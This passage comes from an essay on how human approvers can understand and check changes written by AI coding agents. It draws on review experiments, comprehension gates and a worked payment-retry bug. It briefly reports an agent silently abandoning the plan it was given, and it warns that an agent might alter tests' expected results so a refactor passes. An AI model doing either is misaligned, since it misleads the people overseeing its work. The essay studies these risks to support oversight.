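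Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added five seconds to a six-line section that usually took about 15 seconds. It added 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex section of 25 lines, but made little difference on very short sections. However, the label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between points, which Khojah and colleagues used to measure thoroughness because short jumps suggest close reading. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they spent longer on it.

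Twelve participants also said the label changed the criteria they used to judge the code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. In the shop's retry code, only the second group would be likely to notice the double charge. But the researchers didn't score how many of the planted faults people found, so the experiment can't show whether either approach works.

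A larger experiment found that disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated code or its author. In late 2025, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code. For each one, a random label gave the author's job level and stated whether the author had used AI. Participants did, however, rate the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

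Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the label may not have seemed unusual to them, and some may not have noticed it. The label also described a person who had used AI, not an agent working alone. The effect of seniority still matters for agent-written code, because an approver may be easier on the retry if a principal engineer submits it, even though that engineer may not have read it.

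Labels may work better where AI-written code is still unusual. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its case for labels mainly on a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 participants were poor at recognising machine-written code without help. Those who knew where the code came from checked it more in some respects and were better at repairing it. But the paper warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. Many teams that rely on agents are probably close to that point.

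The complexity of the code may matter more than who wrote it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied how complex the code was, whether the revision was labelled as coming from a person or an AI, and whether it was correct. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

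Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what an approver does, because it recorded whether people accepted something they should have rejected. Reviewers were more likely to accept a wrong revision when the code was complex. Participants in the eye-tracking study spent the most time on complex labelled code, but this result suggests that longer reading doesn't guarantee a better decision.

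### Why such code is hard to review

Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers making a difficult change to unfamiliar code by hand wouldn't get far without understanding it. But when an agent makes the change and the tests pass, a person can misunderstand the code and still accept it.

Spinellis doubts that people will notice this themselves. Psychologists have found that people think they understand devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers in far more detail than they do, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. He expects the same to be true of algorithms and software designs. He thinks junior programmers are at greater risk, because people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability.

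He also thinks AI-written faults are harder to spot. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention or a wrong assumption, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them. A language model produces code that looks likely to be correct, so its faults look plausible too. People also tend to trust automated systems too much. They accept wrong suggestions and miss omissions, as the shop's approver might miss the absent idempotency key.

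The argument about the natural check is about requesters, because someone reviewing a colleague's code could always approve it without understanding it. With agent-written code, the approver no longer has an author to ask, but that doesn't make the code harder to read.

There is some evidence that people can judge their own understanding of code better than Spinellis suggests. Oertel and colleagues' participants had some sense of how well they understood their code, but they had written it or worked on it with a chatbot, while an approver may only have read it. Spinellis ends by advising reviewers to be even more vigilant, but that is hard to do if they can't tell when they have misunderstood something.

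Researchers have much the same difficulty, because none of these studies measures understanding directly. Suppose one approver spends ten minutes on the shop's retry, leaves three comments about the needless four-second wait, asks for a change and approves the corrected version. A survey, a comment count or an eye-tracking recording would suggest careful work, although customers would still pay twice. Suppose another approver, a payments specialist, glances at the function, asks the requester in person about lost replies, and approves it without comment once the agent has added an idempotency key. A study of GitHub records would find little sign of scrutiny. Even a correct decision in the experiment with 385 participants is only indirect evidence of understanding, since people can reject a faulty revision for the wrong reason.

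### Would a rule produce only signatures?

A sceptic could conclude that requiring approvers to understand agent-written changes is pointless, because busy reviewers would approve as they do now and the team would gain only a tick beside "I understand this change". Manji (2026), writing about a financial technology startup in *Who Approved This?*, observes that an approval record can't show what any person read or decided.

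An episode in the Microsoft experiment supports the sceptic. Inline comments were optional at first, and some participants left none, even on code with planted bugs. Butler and colleagues therefore required at least one comment for the rest of the study, but participants could meet this requirement without looking for the bugs.

Approving code without scrutinising it can also be worse than not approving it, because a requester who sees the approval may not ask the payment provider about repeated charges.

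The objection shows that people would follow the rule poorly, but it doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary. The retry can charge customers twice whether or not the approver signed honestly. If developers kept claiming to have run tests they hadn't run, a team would keep the tests but have a server run them and block the merge if they failed. Similarly, a team whose approvers sign without understanding the code has a reason to look for a check that an approver can fail.

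Reviewers seem to want more than a named maintainer for AI-written code. When Rahman and colleagues asked what information is most useful before a review, 33.9% chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-written code, compared with 16.3% for human-written code. The share who chose a named maintainer was similar for both (12.6% and 13.8%). The researchers add that a statement isn't enough by itself, and that submitters should also supply evidence that a reviewer can challenge.

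Better checks answer the objection only if approvers have time to understand the changes they approve. If an approver gets 20 agent-written changes a day and can understand five, a stricter check will show that the other 15 weren't understood but won't help anyone understand them. The team has to merge fewer changes, find more reviewers or stop requiring understanding for some kinds of change. If it drops the requirement, it should say so. A pull request for the weekly sales report could state that nobody has read the code, so that people who use the figures know to check them.

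## How much understanding does a given change need, and how can a team check it?

An approver who can understand only five of the day's 20 agent-written changes has to choose which five, and how well to understand each. Developers already make such choices informally. Some participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment were willing to understand AI-written code less well when it was simple, easy to verify or did nothing critical. A team can make these choices in advance, before anyone is tired or in a hurry.

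### What raises or lowers the need

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) proposes basing the depth of review on what happens if the code breaks, how long it will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. It also matters how easily the team can undo the damage, how much other code depends on the change, and how good the independent checks are.

These factors call for different kinds of understanding. If a mistake would do serious or lasting harm, the approver has to know the consequences. If other code depends on the change, the approver has to know which code that is and what behaviour it relies on. If the code will be in use for a long time, the rationale is important, because somebody will eventually need to know what they can safely change. Good independent checks reduce the need to understand behaviour and mechanism, but only for the cases they cover.

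A team that added up points for each factor might wrongly rate the payment retry as less risky than a long rewrite of the shop's help pages, because the retry is short, changes one function and is easy to remove. A safer method is to let the worst factor set the minimum level of understanding, and to ignore any check that would miss the harm in question. For example, the retry's tests run every line but would not detect a double charge.

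Somebody also has to assign the rating. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk, then spends a few minutes confirming the ones rated safe and reads the dangerous ones carefully. This saves time, but an agent that overlooked the lost reply when writing the retry may overlook it again when rating it. A rule based on what the code touches avoids this problem. One practitioner article reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues singles out authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations for especially strong human ownership. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon that required two-person review and formal documentation for changes to around 335 critical systems.

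Ratings go out of date too. Osmani warns that a project can gain users while its developers keep the habits they had when nobody depended on it. For example, a chart made for one meeting may become one that the finance team opens every Monday.

### Does every change need one person who understands it?

Storey suggests that teams may want at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. One reason to include minor changes is that calling a change minor means judging its consequences, and that judgement can be wrong. Yang, for example, thought he was only colouring text when he made tlparse slow on very long files. Another reason is that the requester remembers the purpose of a change best on the day of the merge. Small gaps in understanding can also add up, as they did for the student team in Storey's course.

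But "fully" has no obvious limit, since fully understanding the retry could include understanding the payment provider's servers and the network in between. Tavantzis and colleagues propose sufficiency as the standard, so incomplete understanding is a problem only if the team needs more to do its work. Comparing the time spent with the benefit supports the same standard for short-lived code, since an hour spent studying a script that the shop will delete on Friday is usually wasted.

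A workable compromise is to require a little understanding of every change and much more of some. For every change, one person should know which data it can read or alter, which services it can contact, what other code uses it and how to undo it. Checking this takes a minute if the code is isolated, and also shows the person whether it is. They can skip how the code works and why it was written that way unless one of the factors gives them a reason to look.

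A team can meet this minimum for many changes at once. If the shop runs all its throwaway scripts on a machine with no network access and a read-only copy of the data, someone has to understand that setup only once, instead of establishing the limits of each script separately. Automated approval could then be reasonable for those scripts. Storey's stricter requirement makes more sense for the payment code, where no such setup limits the damage.

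### Three decisions at the shop

Suppose the shop has three agent-written changes waiting. The first is a script that draws a chart for Friday's meeting. The second refactors the module that calculates delivery charges but should leave every charge the same. The third is the payment retry.

| | Chart script | Delivery refactor | Payment retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | A misleading slide | Wrong delivery charges | Customers pay twice |
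| Undoing it | Delete the script and correct the slide | Restore the old code and correct some orders | Restore the old code, then trace and refund payments |
| Code that depends on it | None | Basket, checkout and invoices | Checkout |
| Expected lifetime | Until Friday | Years | Years |
| Independent checks | One day's figures, counted by hand | 200 older tests and last month's orders | None for a lost reply |

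The chart script uses an exported log to show failed checkouts per day. The requester is probably its only approver, and needs to know what it does and the basics of what it can access. They don't need to know how the plotting code works or why the agent chose its charting library. A colleague who knows the log can explain what its entries mean. This matters because once the retry is live, a single failed checkout can produce three timeouts, so a script that counts timeouts would show a sharp rise in failures. The requester can catch this error by counting one day's failed orders by hand.

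The requester would be right to refuse the script if it required write access to the live database or uploaded customers' details to a charting website. They should also take another look before using the chart to help decide whether to change payment providers, because a wrong figure could then do lasting harm.

For the refactor, the approver needs to know that behaviour hasn't changed, and tests can show most of this. The team can also run last month's orders through the old and new versions and compare the charges. A tool can list the other files that call the module, which helps the approver judge the consequences of the change. The approver doesn't have to follow every line, but should know where the main parts have moved, since the next maintainer will have to find them.

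In a refactor, the rationale needs the most human attention. A refactor is supposed to make code easier to work with, but colleagues who knew the old layout have to learn the new one. An approver can reasonably ask for an example of a future change that it will make easier, such as adding a courier. If nobody can give one, the approver should refuse the refactor even if it works. They should also refuse it if the agent altered the tests' expected results or changed the code's behaviour.

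The payment retry needs an approver who personally understands the consequences and how the function behaves when something fails. The requester can supply the rationale in a note that compares the loop with a queue and records where the one-second pause came from. A payments specialist can explain how the provider treats repeated requests, and the tests can confirm the number of attempts. But the approver has to put these facts together, and that takes some knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose the specialist asks for an idempotency key, the label that lets the provider recognise a repeated payment, and the agent adds one like this:

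```python
for attempt in range(3):
    key = new_key()
    try:
        return provider.charge(order.card, order.total, key)
    except Timeout:
        sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

The function now sends a key, but it creates a new one for each attempt, so the provider treats the three attempts as separate payments and can still charge the customer twice. The function should create the key once, before the loop, or derive it from the order number. An approver who had only heard that the code "now uses idempotency keys" would miss the bug.

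Even in the correct version, the shop can tell a customer that a payment failed when it succeeded. This happens if the provider charges the card but all three replies get lost. The customer may then place a new order, which would have a new key, and be charged again. So the approver should also ask whether the shop checks with the provider before it reports a failure.

The approver should refuse the retry until someone can explain what happens after a lost reply, a test covers that case, and the shop has a way to find and refund wrong charges. Osmani would also want two different AI reviewers, a security check, and a person who owns the payment system. Tavantzis and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing explanation as a gap to close before merging, not a reason to reject the work.

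### Making a change easier to understand

Small changes are easier to understand because a reader can keep the whole change in mind. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review never generates more code than they can review in one sitting, and Willison points out that a coding agent can easily split a large change into several small ones. But people don't always ask it to, and Osmani cites a report by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, in which agents' pull requests were 51% larger on average.

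A team can easily meet a size limit without understanding the code any better. A submitter can split one bad design into ten harmless-looking pull requests, and ten approvers can each accept one without anyone considering the whole design. Small changes can also be risky, as the seven-line retry shows.

A plan agreed before coding helps most with rationale, because the team can still easily change its approach. A one-page plan for the retry could compare the loop with the queue and state that a timeout doesn't mean the payment failed. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer working alone, who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. He puts his effort into detailed plans instead, and an automated gate checks the results. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) recommends keeping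 the plan with the change to help other people start to understand the code.

But a plan shows only what people intended. The agent that Willison asked to run SLOCCount's original code abandoned that plan without his noticing. Agents may also write the plans, and people can skim those as they skim code. To guard against skimming, Alderson, a developer who blogs about coding agents, has the agent quiz him on a difficult plan before the work starts. He thinks this catches more problems than reading pages of the agent's prose.

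### Checks that a person can fail

A team also needs a way to check whether someone understands a change, and passing tests doesn't show this. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot. One passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain the solution. Another passed only 31 but explained the solution well, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee working code either.

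| Check | What it can reveal | How people can fake it or let it become routine |
|---|---|---|
| A statement in one's own words | Whether the person can connect what the code does with why it works | Rewording the agent's description |
| Predicting the result of an edge case | Whether their picture of the code is accurate | Running the code first, or choosing an easy case |
| Tracing one critical path | Whether they know the mechanism where a fault would hurt | Tracing the path on which nothing goes wrong |
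| Questions from a second person | Gaps in the rationale and consequences | Passing on a chatbot's answers, or asking the same questions every time |
| A comprehension gate | Whether they can answer set questions before the code goes in | Guessing, or having an AI answer |

Reading every line isn't in the table because it produces nothing others can check. Willison (2026) also argues that it has never been the most effective way to validate a change.

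A team has good reason to ask for a statement in the person's own words. *ExplainRoute* (2026), a paper on programming tutors, notes that research on learning consistently finds that people gain understanding more by putting an explanation together than by reading a correct one. A useful statement gives a condition that a colleague can check, such as "The function charges again whenever no reply arrives, which is safe only because the provider ignores repeated keys." "The function retries the payment if the provider is slow" is less useful because it could come straight from the pull request. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers want statements of this general kind, but they call for controlled experiments on whether such statements affect approvals.

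A prediction is harder to fake, because running the code shows whether it was right. The shop's approver could write down what the customer would see, and how much they would have paid, if all three replies went missing, then run that case as a test. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes a similar tool for students, "Trace and Predict", which steps through AI-written code and pauses at difficult lines until the student predicts the value of a variable. It reveals the answer after a third wrong guess, so a student can get through by guessing.

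People don't often look for such cases when the code seems fine. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) studied how people judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. In the main experiment, 86 programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

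Ten other programmers then thought aloud as they worked. They judged an assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of these cases they worked through an example that made it fail, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in seven cases out of 12. A team therefore gains most from requiring a difficult example when a change looks right, because people are least likely to try one unprompted then.

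A second person can ask about things the approver never considered. A payments specialist would ask the shop's approver about lost replies, and a customer service manager might ask how staff would recognise a double charge. In a live conversation, the approver also has less chance to consult a chatbot. The practice loses its value if the same two colleagues always question each other and learn what the other will ask.

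### Do comprehension gates work?

A comprehension gate makes passing one of these checks a condition for accepting the code. Sankaranarayanan's experiment with novices seems to be the only trial of one so far. The gate applied before any merge, when a participant tried to add AI-written code to a file. A second AI model scored their explanation of the code from one to five, and they could add the code only once they scored at least three. That score required them to explain how parts of the code worked together and why, as well as what it did. If they fell short, the model asked questions that pointed towards what they had missed.

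The 26 people in this group reached the gate 172 times and needed an average of 2.4 attempts each time. Of the rejected explanations, 62% merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code. At first, 72% of the group described the gate as annoying or an obstacle. But of those who later managed the repair without AI, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. One participant who tried to pass the gate with empty restatements finished the app and then failed the repair.

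The group's failure rate on the repair was about half that of people who had used AI freely. But Sankaranarayanan can't rule out that the interruption helped by slowing people down, regardless of what they wrote. He also suggests that experts, who already have good mental models, might find a gate just a nuisance. The experiment also didn't test whether people keep answering carefully after many gates.

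Developers have already built gates for real pull requests. *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request* introduces PR Quiz, which uses an AI model to write questions about a change and blocks the merge until someone passes. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a similar tool that has Claude write multiple-choice questions from the edited lines. Neither maker reports testing whether people who pass understand their code better.

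Multiple choice makes guessing easy if a gate repeats its questions and shows which answers were wrong. With four options per question, a person can rule out one wrong option each time and pass by the fourth attempt without reading anything. PR Quiz lets a team limit attempts, but a developer can still give the questions to another AI, as several people remarked when the tool's maker announced it.

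The questions may be a bigger weakness. If a model writes them from the retry's edited lines, they will probably cover how many times the function tries and how long it waits. They are less likely to cover a lost reply, which doesn't appear in those lines. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between questions about maintainability, which reviewers can often answer from the nearby lines, and questions about functional faults, which require them to understand the change as a whole.

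AI-written questions can also have wrong answers. Mergify, a company whose product manages merges, has an internal quiz that links each answer to an existing test, so that a developer who disagrees can read the test. But the quiz has the same gaps as the tests, so at the shop it would have no question about a lost reply. More simply, the payments specialist could write one permanent question to be asked about every change to the payment folder: what happens if the provider charges the card and the shop never receives the reply? People will eventually memorise the answer, but even then the question would remind them of the danger.

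Litt uses his own five-question quiz as a "speed regulator" that stops him from working with an agent faster than he can follow. He has little reason to cheat on a quiz he gives himself, but people would have more reason to cheat on a compulsory one, especially if managers see the results. Tavantzis and colleagues warn against using comprehension scores to judge individuals, because people would then have a reason to hide what they don't understand.

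### When explanations help, and when they only reassure

An agent can explain its own change, and approvers can learn a lot from the explanation if it helps them navigate the code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues with Ivie, a tool that places short explanations next to newly generated code. Programmers using Ivie answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using an ordinary chatbot in their editor.

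Kaufman and Murali found no such benefit. Most of the assertions that their participants judged came with an AI-written comment explaining them, and even accurate comments did not significantly improve people's judgements. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were harmful because they made participants significantly more confident than having no comment did, without making them more accurate. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 62.7% with no comment, a difference that could be due to chance.

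The two results are compatible because Yan and colleagues tested whether people knew what code did, while Kaufman and Murali tested whether people could tell that something was wrong. An explanation can help a lot with the first and little with the second, particularly if it omits the same thing as the code. An agent might correctly describe the retry's loop, pauses and final error, yet leave the approver more confident and no better informed about double charges. Both experiments used older models, so current ones may write more complete explanations, but a gap in a fluent explanation would be no easier to notice.

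Explanations can also improve people's opinion of the AI. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), the way an AI reviewer presented its explanations affected how reliable and capable participants thought it was. Greater trust is useful if the AI deserves it, but an approver can't tell whether it does from the explanation alone. A developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) checks an agent's work against its closing summary and concludes that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This check would catch work that doesn't match the summary, but not a misunderstanding of the request.

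Kenton Varda, an engineer quoted by Willison (2026), banned his team from using AI to write descriptions of their changes. He found that the descriptions listed details he could see in the code and omitted the broader purpose he needed to make sense of it. The person who requested the change is often the best one to explain that purpose, and can usually do so in two sentences.

Approvers can get more from tools that give them something to explore. Another developer in the oversight study asks an agent to diagram how data flows through a large pull request, then uses the diagram to check whether the main parts connect properly. Litt had an agent build a debugger that let him step through a program he was struggling to follow. He could have let the agent do the debugging, but says he came to understand the program by doing it himself.

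In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues tested a more ambitious tool, a map that shows what each part of a project does, how the parts relate and which ones the agent has just changed. Sixteen developers used a coding agent to extend a program that converts text into web pages. Eight had the map and a chat panel, and eight had only the chat. All sixteen completed the three tasks and passed every test. But when they answered questions about the features they had just added, the median scores were only 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it.

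The map may have changed what people learned. Each group earned 44 points on these questions. The group with the map earned 37 for knowing how parts of the project related and seven for knowing exactly where things were in the code, while the chat-only group earned 27 and 17. Knowing how parts relate is generally more useful to an approver, because a search can find a function but won't show what might break if it changes. However, each group had only eight people, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and an AI model scored the answers without a human check.

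The people with the map also trusted the agent somewhat less. Even so, all eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They had the map to help them understand the project, but the tests were passing and nothing required them to use it.
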